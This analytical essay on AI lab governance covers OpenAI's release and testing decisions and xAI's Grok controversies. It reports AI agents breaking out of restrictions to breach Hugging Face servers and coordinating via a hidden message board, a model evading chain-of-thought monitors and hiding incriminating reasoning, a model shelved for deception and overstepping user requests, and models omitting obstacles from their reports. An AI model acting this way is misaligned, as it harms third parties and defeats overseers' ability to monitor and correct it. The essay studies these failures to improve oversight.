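The first entry comes from Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and the second from eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The next two dates come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

If a model has Critical cyber capability, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote in the same document that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but Astra reached it before OpenAI had done so.

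After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls but held back certain larger runs for longer. When it later found that Astra might be Critical, it paused only the work that did not comply with its new requirements.

Whether OpenAI followed the rule depends on how strictly one reads it. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped developing Astra until it had written down what a Critical standard required. OpenAI could reasonably answer that it had not yet confirmed the model's level in early August, and that the new requirements provided the missing standard. The pauses were also probably expensive. But the company was writing the standard while developing the model that had to meet it, and the same leadership had an interest in both.

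The judgement that Astra was ready rested on several kinds of evidence. In tests designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also used the Hugging Face incident to build a test that gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of tests, and Astra in none.

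These are large improvements, but they don't show whether the risk was acceptable. If each attempt to trick the model independently had an 8.5% chance of success, someone who made eight attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915⁸ is 51%). Real attempts aren't independent. OpenAI also had other layers of protection, including misuse monitoring and limits on who could use the most advanced cyber capabilities, but someone still had to decide that the layers together were enough.

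One of those layers, chain-of-thought monitoring, had become weaker. OpenAI monitors the reasoning a model writes out before answering for signs that it is about to do something unauthorised. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what this reasoning contained and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI considered this acceptable partly because Astra was less likely to break restrictions in the first place.

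Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the card to explain more clearly how the tests related to Astra's training, and added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The company deserves credit for publishing that warning. The people who approved the release should have seen the same warning on 1 September, and they may have.

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote "we believe" when stating that the safeguards were sufficient under its framework. The announcement doesn't name the SAG, the SSC or the executive who made the decision, or indicate that any of them disagreed. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that paying ChatGPT users would get the model "in the coming days".

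### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had scrapped the release, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Jain said it had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them.

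This is the clearest known case of OpenAI abandoning a finished or nearly finished model for safety reasons. It is quite different from the Astra delay in August, because a delay lets a company keep the product and add protection, whereas OpenAI gave up this release altogether.

The decision fits OpenAI's promise after the flattery episode to block launches over certain behaviours, including deception, even if other measurements looked good. More recently, OpenAI introduced "blocking" alignment tests for Astra, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. A model must pass these tests before the company's own staff can use it widely. According to Ray, Jain stressed that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe during internal use as well as after release.

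The Preparedness Framework could have led to the same result. When a model is dangerous enough to need strong safeguards, OpenAI may rely partly on the claim that the model is well aligned, which the framework describes as having shown "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception or scheming. If GPT-6.1 was as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra, a high level of deception would have undermined that claim. The SAG could then have found the safeguards insufficient and recommended against release.

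It is not known whether the SSC stopped the release. The public explanation refers to OpenAI's standards without identifying the body that applied them. Most likely, Jain's teams found the problem and the company's leadership agreed to drop the release, with or without a formal recommendation from the SAG. The SSC may have known about the decision or even pressed for it, but there is no public evidence that it overruled anyone. If it had overruled management, Jain would have been an odd choice to announce the decision, since Jain is part of management.

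There seems to be no public record of the SSC overruling management on any other release either. The committee keeps its proceedings confidential, so this is weak evidence that it has never done so. Outsiders would probably have heard about a dramatic dispute over a flagship model, as they did about the directors' dispute with Altman in 2023. They would be much less likely to hear about it if Kolter asked for two more weeks of tests and got them.

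On the day it confirmed the shelving, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a proposal for the stage before release. OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a method of training a model by rewarding it for good results. The proposal draws on the "safety case" in aviation or nuclear power, a detailed argument from evidence that a system is safe enough. OpenAI called the full version an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to put the practice into rules.

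### The release of GPT-6.2

GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, came out in mid-November, about seven weeks after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reported that the two models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The company said extra instructions in Codex, its programming tool, substantially reduced the problem there.

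OpenAI released one model with a known weakness in honesty shortly after shelving another for deception. The released model's weakness, failing to mention a missing file, is a mild form of dishonesty, and it would be unreasonable to demand that every model improve on every test. The difference between the two models may have been large, but the decision was still a matter of judgement. The rule that deception can block a launch does not specify how much deception is enough to block one.

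On 18 November OpenAI described its current controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It keeps models in sandboxes (closed-off computer environments) during research. It tests their alignment and monitors them closely before and during use by its own staff, and after public release it adds protection against misuse and misalignment on a large scale. The company says these stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

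In the older process, review came just before launch, when the company had already spent most of the money and perhaps announced the date, as with GPT-4o. Controls that begin during research, such as a test that a model must pass before employees can use it, apply when stopping wastes less money and fewer people outside the company are waiting. The chief executive would have less reason to override them, even with the same authority to do so.

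OpenAI has also brought in outside assessors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published two days earlier, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as organisations that will independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. An assessor with the right to publish can give the board and the public information that does not come through management. The right to publish is not a right to stop a launch, but it could make the SSC's right to do so more useful.

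### Whether the chain now binds

The argument that OpenAI's safety tests constrain its releases begins with what the company gave up in 2026. It declared its own model Critical, though no calculation required it to, and then delayed the release and some of the model's training. It also abandoned GPT-6.1 a few weeks before the planned launch, while competing closely with Anthropic and Google. A company that treated its safety tests as a formality would probably have described GPT-6.1's deception as a known limitation and released the model anyway. OpenAI had done something similar in April 2025, when it went ahead with a release despite a tester's warning about flattery.

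The rules for approving a release are also stronger than they were for GPT-4o. A launch can now be blocked for a model's bad behaviour as well as for its dangerous capabilities, and some of the tests come before internal use. The SSC no longer includes Altman, and state officials have an interest in its power. Staff seem to think the committee is worth appealing to. After OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in October, they wrote to the SSC and the SAG because, as Korbak, Wang and Balesni put it in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, these bodies "hold oversight responsibility for safety".

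The opposing argument is that leadership agreed each time. Nobody has described Altman wanting to release GPT-6.1 and being unable to. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's leaders had many reasons of their own to avoid another incident, especially if they hoped to sell shares to the public. Under the framework, they could still have rejected the SAG's advice or gone ahead without it. They also appoint the SAG's members and organise the people who supply its evidence.

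The shelving of GPT-6.1 is only weak evidence that the chain binds, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose someone initially thinks it equally likely that the chain binds and that it works only when leadership agrees. They might expect OpenAI to shelve such a model 90% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second, because its leaders had reason to be cautious that autumn. Learning that OpenAI shelved the model should then raise their confidence that the chain binds from 50% to only about 56%.

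If the same person learned instead that Altman had fought for the release and lost, their confidence would rise to 90%. This assumes that a chain that depends on leadership's agreement would stop a launch in those circumstances 10% of the time, perhaps because the chief executive gave way to avoid a scandal. All these percentages are invented, but a disputed decision is more informative than an undisputed one under any plausible set of them.

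On balance, the 2026 decisions are good evidence that OpenAI's leaders took safety tests more seriously than they had in 2024, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have stopped those leaders if they hadn't. The SSC has the best claim to that power. It could make the claim more credible, without revealing much confidential information, by publishing each year how many releases it had reviewed, how many it had delayed and how many of those delays management had opposed.

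## Warnings before the 2026 Hugging Face incident

Staff have usually been training and testing a model for months before its release review, and they may already be using it in their own work. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define "internal deployment" as the use of a system only within the company that built it. They found that there seemed to be no rules for governing it.

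Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got past restrictions on their internet access and reached outside systems, including Hugging Face's. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. No person directed them to do this. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

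The agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI runs such tests before a release review to learn which safeguards a model will need, and the review uses the results as evidence. OpenAI ran these tests without some of the protections its public products have, in order to measure the models' full ability. A review of release plans could not have caught the danger, which arose during the testing itself.

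### What people at OpenAI knew

Months before the incident, two employees emailed top executives to say they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. New York Times reporters saw the messages (*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, 2026). The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards, according to the article's text in Business Standard, published under the same title (2026).

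The executives replied to the warnings and gave a reason for their choice, so it is not quite accurate to say they ignored them. They may well have had the right to make that choice. Press accounts don't name the executives, so it is hard to say whether they were responsible for security, the schedule, or both.

OpenAI employees told the *Times* that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions on security. They said Altman was not deeply involved, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the article. According to the same summary, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He added that OpenAI had slowed some of its research and needed to improve its safety work faster. Brockman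 has acknowledged that OpenAI underestimated its models' hacking skills and told CNBC that the company takes the incident extremely seriously, as The Next Web reported in *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*.

OpenAI's account partly supports the two employees. The company did not run its chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks a model's written reasoning, on the tests involved in the incident. It later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It is not known whether the employees had asked for this kind of monitoring. The deadline the executives cited may have applied to other tests, since OpenAI did not plan to release the main model involved.

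After the emails came several more specific warnings. The dates below are from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | An internal team |
| 27 June | A security tool flags suspicious activity, and responders trace it to a hacking test | On-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
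| 5 July | After agents crash an internal service, OpenAI opens a security incident | Leaders of the incident response |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | Not stated |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody |
| 19 July | A new alert leads to an investigation, and staff begin stopping the tests | Security responders |

OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. The engineers who noticed unauthorised traffic in May did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, according to a UN panel's account summarised by Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*

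The loss of information between 27 June and 5 July is more troubling than the May team's failure to recognise what it was seeing, which is fairly easy to forgive. On 27 June responders worked out that the agents were using an improvised message board to communicate and move around the network. Eight days later, OpenAI says, the existence of the board and the significance of the agents' messages "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Those leaders were dealing with a more serious break-in by the same kind of agents, and colleagues had already found part of the explanation.

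Sharing warnings can make a large difference, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the odds that the agents are seriously out of control start at 1 to 50, or about 2%, and each warning is four times as likely if they are than if they aren't. Someone who hears one warning should raise their estimate to about 7%, while someone who hears three independent warnings should raise it to 56%. Three groups that each know of a different warning could all reasonably let a test continue, although any of them would stop it after sharing their warnings.

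### Who could stop a test

OpenAI's technical report says the on-call staff "advised" on 27 June that stopping the test was not required. If that was only advice, someone else had the authority to decide, and the report doesn't say who. Axios says the staff made the decision themselves.

Their reasons are not public. They may have taken suspicious activity as a sign that the test was working, since it was designed to see how well the models could hack. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical commentary, criticizes OpenAI's report for including almost none of its employees' reasoning. This omission is serious because a responder who thought the activity was harmless needs better training or information, whereas one who thought that only an executive could interrupt the test needs more authority.

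Responders were able to stop activity in practice. They took the compromised service offline on 5 July, and on 19 July they began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the first alert. It is less clear who had a duty to do so, and who approved the restart on 7 July. OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which may have named people for some of these decisions. But in August it promised to "clarify decision rights" for incidents of this kind, including the rights to pause activity, isolate systems and approve their restoration, which comes close to admitting that staff had not been sure who decided.

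OpenAI has since specified that when monitoring software raises one of its most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, a test seems to have continued unless someone decided to stop it.

The rule might still not have stopped the test on 27 June. That alert was real, but it came from a network security tool, and someone would have had to judge whether the activity was severe enough. A responder who considered it a normal part of a hacking test would probably have decided it wasn't.

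Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a stricter standard, which would require a company to name the person who owns each consequential decision, give the date the arrangement began, publish a number that outsiders can measure, and show that it has used or tested its power to stop. OpenAI has published the 30-minute limit and has stopped tests, but it has not publicly named anyone with that power. A named individual can't be on call every night, so a named role with a published rota might be more sensible.

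They also point to the cord on Toyota production lines, which any worker can pull to stop the factory without being punished. A similar right would have helped the two employees who sent the emails, if they had been in a position to use it. It would have made little difference on 27 June, because the responders did not think the test needed stopping.

### A failure of the model or of the company

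The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that the immediate lesson of the incident was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents.

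Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated the breach mainly as a fault in the models when it was a failure of corporate oversight. They argue that this makes corporate misconduct look like a technical mystery and draws attention away from liability. They have a point about 27 June, when the question is simply why a company carried on with a test. But poor oversight does not explain why the agents attacked outside systems, and the panel did criticise OpenAI's security.

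Rosenbacke and colleagues report that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test records and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Google and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic found its cases only because it searched past records, so a company with no known incidents may not have looked.

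An outside warning had also come from METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June and describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge. The warning was too general to give anyone at OpenAI a reason to stop a particular test, but it made the message board harder to dismiss as a curiosity.

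OpenAI brought in the research groups METR and Redwood Research to study what had happened. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say that they worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and that their review covered 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked for a review of only 7 to 13 July. The investigators are better placed to know the scope, but both date ranges exclude the May sightings and the employees' emails. The investigators studied the agents' behaviour and did not set out to explain why the staff let the tests continue.

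METR wants companies to log such incidents routinely and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's main questions are about the models' motives and how training produced them. Such an investigation would be more useful if the investigators also asked who saw each warning and what those people thought they were allowed to do.

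State officials may get some answers sooner. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and 15 states have told it to preserve documents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI conceded in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", though it wrote "could have" in its technical report of the same day.

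### The promise of employee-level access

On 12 September, following a similar pledge by Anthropic's chief executive, Altman committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", in the words of a letter by Korbak and colleagues. This access could let outsiders see such warnings.

Unlike an evaluator on a six-day visit with fixed dates, one who was there all year could ask about May without waiting for OpenAI to put it in scope. The evaluator's career also wouldn't depend on the executives whose schedule a warning might disrupt. But outside evaluators would still have no power to halt a test, and OpenAI's own staff had seen the traffic without recognising its importance.

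"Employee-like" is also vague, because a new recruit and the head of security are both employees but don't see the same things. The pledge would be easier to check if OpenAI listed the systems and meetings open to evaluators, and said who could refuse a request and how quickly they had to explain the refusal.

### Three dismissals

On 1 October, less than three weeks after Altman's pledge, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact during the Hugging Face investigation, Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and Wang helped lead a programme on safety cases.

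When OpenAI fired three safety researchers, it said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On 8 October the three published a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the company's Mission Advisory Council. OpenAI answered the next day that a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). OpenAI disputes that it punished them for speaking out about safety (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, NPR, 2026).

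Their explanations differ, and the complaint about unclear rules fits some better than others. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter says the investigation had no precedent, that "internal policies were being developed in real time", and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.

Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, Balesni discussed this work with board members and senior executives, kept managers informed, removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and understood that senior people supported the work. This account doesn't identify who had the right to approve each disclosure. With several senior people apparently in favour, an employee could easily have thought they had permission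 that nobody had formally given.

Wang's case, which has little to do with outside groups, concerns access to an executive's email that OpenAI had given her for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked IT to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but IT failed to do so, and she then opened a sensitive message by accident. She reported this to the executive within minutes.

OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it has not disclosed the details. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, which conflicts with Korbak's account of what he was told. The three deny leaking a story about OpenAI's models to *The Information*. They say OpenAI never raised with them a rumoured allegation about sharing a board-level memo.

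Both sides could be partly right about the rules. A company can have a clear general ban on sharing sensitive information and still leave an employee unsure how it applies to an investigator the company invited in. Publishing the relevant policy, with confidential details removed, would let outsiders judge whether it covered Korbak's conversations. Without records, it would be harder to establish what each person shared.

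The timing is weak evidence of retaliation, though it looks suspicious. People who work on a sensitive investigation with outside groups know more secrets than most employees and have more chances to break a rule. A company that enforced its information rules fairly might still dismiss more people from that investigation than from elsewhere.

The letter warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to end its work with METR. That hasn't happened, and in November OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors. The letter also warned that colleagues might stop speaking up, which is harder to test because unsent warnings leave no record. This risk matters even if OpenAI had good grounds to dismiss all three, because the emails about monitoring came from employees, and others in that position now have to guess which conversations are safe.

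### An internal deployment team and an overseeing board

Stix, Balesni and colleagues proposed a system for such decisions in 2025. Most of them worked at Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people.

Under one proposal, each developer would extend its safety framework to systems that only its own staff use. An Internal Deployment Team of technical and governance staff would test a system before colleagues could use it. The team would also limit access and report the test results. A separate Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would then decide whether to allow internal use, for what purposes and by whom. Independent experts could sit on the board, as could government officials if the system had serious implications for national security.

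The board would continue its oversight after granting approval. It could review internal use daily, audit access after near misses, demand updates from the team and set up a channel for employees' concerns. Software could lock out users or systems that broke the rules. If OpenAI had adopted all of this and applied it to its hacking tests, the warnings would probably have gone to different people.

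| Warning | Who received it | Who would probably have received it |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' emails | Top executives | The board, through its channel for concerns |
| Traffic in late May | An internal team | The deployment team, then the board in an update |
| Alert of 27 June | On-call staff | The deployment team, perhaps after an automatic lockout |
| Break-in found on 5 July | Leaders of the incident response | The board, through an audit after a near miss |

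A board of outside experts would most clearly have improved the response to the emails, because it would have had no launch date to protect and months to ask why nobody was monitoring certain tests. Whether it would have helped with the May sighting is less certain, because someone would still have needed to think the sighting worth reporting.

However, Stix and colleagues have the board decide on internal deployment after seeing test results, and at OpenAI the harm occurred during tests of this kind. Read literally, the proposal would have left the board waiting for the deployment team's results while the agents broke into Hugging Face. To close this gap, OpenAI would have had to extend the board's authority to training and to any test of a highly capable model without its usual safeguards.

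A board of outside experts also can't be expected to respond in the middle of the night, and the agents did much of the damage at Hugging Face within 13 hours, according to The Next Web. On-call staff therefore need the authority to stop a test on their own. Stix and colleagues admit that an outside board may fail if others can disband or overrule it, citing what happened to OpenAI's previous directors.

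The board could have been most useful between 5 and 7 July. OpenAI had already taken the compromised service offline, so waiting a few more days would have caused relatively little further disruption. If the tests had needed the board's approval to resume, its members would have had time to ask whether anyone had seen agents behave like this before, and the team that noticed the traffic in May could have told them.

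## Unreviewed changes to xAI's Grok

Outsiders can compare what OpenAI's executives did with the company's written rules, but xAI has published much less about who makes its decisions. Elon Musk founded the company in 2023 and runs it. Its chatbot, Grok, is built into X, the social network Musk bought in 2022. Anyone on X can tag Grok in a post and get a public reply, so one bad instruction to Grok can spoil many replies within hours.

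Many of Grok's instructions are in its system prompt, a text the chatbot receives before every conversation. Editing the prompt takes a few minutes and requires no new training, so people can easily treat an edit as minor.

### A line about Musk and Trump

In February 2025, users reading Grok's public prompt found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder who led engineering, confirmed that the instruction was real and said an employee had added it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). The employee had come from OpenAI and, Babuschkin said, had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". xAI removed the line, and Babuschkin wrote that "Elon was not involved at any point".

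xAI did have some form of review, because Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed the change, according to eWeek. He thought the episode showed the system "working as it should", since open prompts had let users catch the error. That is a fair point about detection, but users could catch it only once it was affecting answers.

xAI may not have objected to the idea behind the instruction as much as its removal suggested. The Decoder (2025) reported a further change that shielded Musk from misinformation claims. Babuschkin defended that one, describing it as a precaution against accidental mentions.

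### "White genocide" and a review that staff could skip

Early on 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt. Newsday reported that an employee had directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI did not say what happened to the people involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

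xAI admitted that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented", in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The process called for a review, but someone with access to the prompt could bypass it. Software can prevent this by blocking a change until a second person approves it.

xAI promised something along those lines. According to Cheddar, it would add checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review", publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, and set up a monitoring team that worked around the clock.

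Requiring a second approver can greatly reduce the risk of a bad change. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50 employees can edit the prompt, and each has a 2% chance of making a seriously ill-judged change in a given year. The chance of at least one such change is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If a reviewer must see every change and catches 90% of the bad ones, the chance that at least one gets through falls to about 10%.

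### Sixteen hours in July

On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly". Over the same holiday weekend, xAI changed the published prompt to tell Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). The new instructions also told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*).

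Within days Grok was praising Hitler. It repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to a letter from lawmakers to Musk (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2025).

xAI apologised and blamed a different change. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, it said, an update to code that feeds into Grok had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported that xAI then deleted the old code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt. Musk's explanation was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

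The holiday change was in xAI's published text, so someone had presumably approved it. Outsiders can't tell how much it contributed compared with the old instructions.

xAI's promises from May had mixed results. Publishing the prompts let reporters read the holiday change almost at once. But the promised review covered edits to the prompt, and on 7 July the old instructions were added through other code. If the promised monitoring team existed by then, it took most of a day to stop Grok from praising Hitler in public.

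xAI released its next model, Grok 4, that month without a safety report. Samuel Marks, a researcher at its competitor Anthropic, called this "reckless", according to Fortune (2025). Marks also pointed to examples of Grok 4 searching for Musk's opinions before answering political questions, though it isn't clear that anyone at xAI intended this.

### Undressing strangers on request

A scandal began in December 2025, when xAI merged its image-editing tools into X, letting anyone with an account ask Grok to alter a photograph. Users were soon asking it to undress real people. The scandal had little to do with a stray edit. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January 2026, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children, according to *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a *Washington Post*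 investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin.

The company had months of warning. In May 2025, Dataconomy (2025) mentioned a report that Grok would remove clothing from photos of women if asked. A post on X about such requests drew more than 27 million views in June. Two people told the *Post* that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could produce illegal images of children or celebrities.

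Those teams also had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact. Sources cited by Gold in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’* said the teams had little or no oversight of what Grok posted. xAI's AI safety team, which was responsible for preventing major harms such as cyberweapons, had two or three members for most of 2025. xAI's acceptable-use policy banned sexualising children and making pornographic likenesses of people, but it was a rule for customers. Neither investigation identifies anyone who had to approve the December launch.

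Musk and xAI did not respond to the *Post*'s detailed questions, and Gold received an automated email reading "Legacy Media Lies". Musk said publicly that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". He said Grok would refuse to make anything illegal, and that "adversarial hacking" might sometimes produce something unexpected, which the company would fix at once. Hacking can't explain much of what happened. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined more than 20,000 of Grok's images and found that 53% of those with people in them showed them in underwear, bikinis or similar clothing. Many users had simply asked for this.

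xAI first limited image generation to paying customers. X then announced that it would block images of real people in revealing clothing "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal", and that the Grok app would do the same. The *Post* found that users in the United States could still make them in the app. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist demand, while federal agencies went on using Grok, as the legal blog Notice & Comment pointed out.

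According to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026), New Mexico sued Musk personally on 1 December 2026, along with xAI, X and SpaceX. The state alleged that Grok had made sexual images of real children in New Mexico and that the companies had ignored staff warnings. The lawsuit alone doesn't show that the January restrictions failed, because the images may predate them.

### What Musk asked for

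According to xAI, the February and May changes to Grok were each made by someone who had the technical access to make them but not the authority. Requiring a second person to approve changes is a good remedy for that problem, but it does little when the owner wants the change, because the approver also works for the owner.

Musk's own statements are the best evidence of his wishes. In August 2025 he promoted Grok's "spicy mode" by recalling that such content had helped earlier technologies, such as VHS, to succeed. In July, after Grok's antisemitic posts, he wrote in a message reproduced by Maginative that he had "spent several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt". The chief executive was therefore working on the same text that employees could no longer change without review. It is not known whether anyone reviewed his edits.

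Reports from inside the company go further but rest mostly on unnamed sources. One source told Gold that Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" and that, at a meeting in the weeks before the scandal, he "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image and video generator. Former employees told the *Post* that in 2025 Musk pushed a metric called "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to Grok, and that xAI loosened its rules on sexual material in the same period.

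Ashley St. Clair, who appeared in some of the images, told the *Post* that Musk often showed her his messages telling engineers to make Grok more "based". She was in a custody dispute with Musk, which is a reason to treat her account with some caution.

None of this shows that Musk ordered anyone to allow images of undressed strangers. He may not have needed to, because an engineer who knows that the owner dislikes restrictions can guess which ones he wouldn't mind removing. The February employee may have similarly guessed how Musk would want Grok to handle criticism of him.

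Around the time of the meeting, three people with safety responsibilities announced that they were leaving: Vincent Stark, the head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led safety in training and reasoning; and Alex Chen, who led work on the model's behaviour. Gold doesn't give their reasons. By February 2026, half of xAI's founding team had also left, according to *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026).

According to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, two former employees told *The Verge* that safety was part of the problem, and one said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". Musk described some of the departures as a restructuring to "improve speed of execution". Both explanations could be true, since safety checks slow a company down.

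Another former engineer, Devin Kim, sued xAI in June 2026. He alleges that it fired him in September 2025 for complaining about Grok's safety, shortly before he was due to present the issue to the company's leaders (Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026)). If he is right, then three months before the image tools went live on X, a warning failed to reach the people who could have acted on it.

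### A framework without a named decider

xAI has published four versions of its safety framework. They differ on who looks after each risk and on what must be true before a release.

| Version | Who looks after a risk | When xAI may release a model |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | An owner for each area, such as cyberattacks | Safeguards count as adequate only if test scores are within set limits, but benefits may outweigh a bad score |
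| August 2025 | "Risk owners", with no areas listed | xAI will "balance various factors", and benefits may outweigh a bad score |
| December 2025 | Risk owners, who also audit compliance | As in August, with a review of test results and safeguards beforehand |
| June 2026 | Risk owners | Only if xAI determines that the risks are acceptable |

In its February draft, xAI (2025) promised an update within three months but did not release it until August. The text that xAI (2025) then adopted did set some limits, such as requiring a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

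In December, xAI (2025) gave the risk owners the job of auditing whether the company followed the framework. They were already responsible for reducing the risks, so they would be checking their own work. Fama and Jensen warn against combining management and control in this way.

The current version has stricter wording. xAI (2026) makes evaluation "a precondition for release" to the public and commits the company to proceed only if the risks are acceptable. But it names no person or committee to decide which risks are acceptable. Its four main risk areas are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Sexualised images of real people are not among them, though xAI says it may assess other risks.

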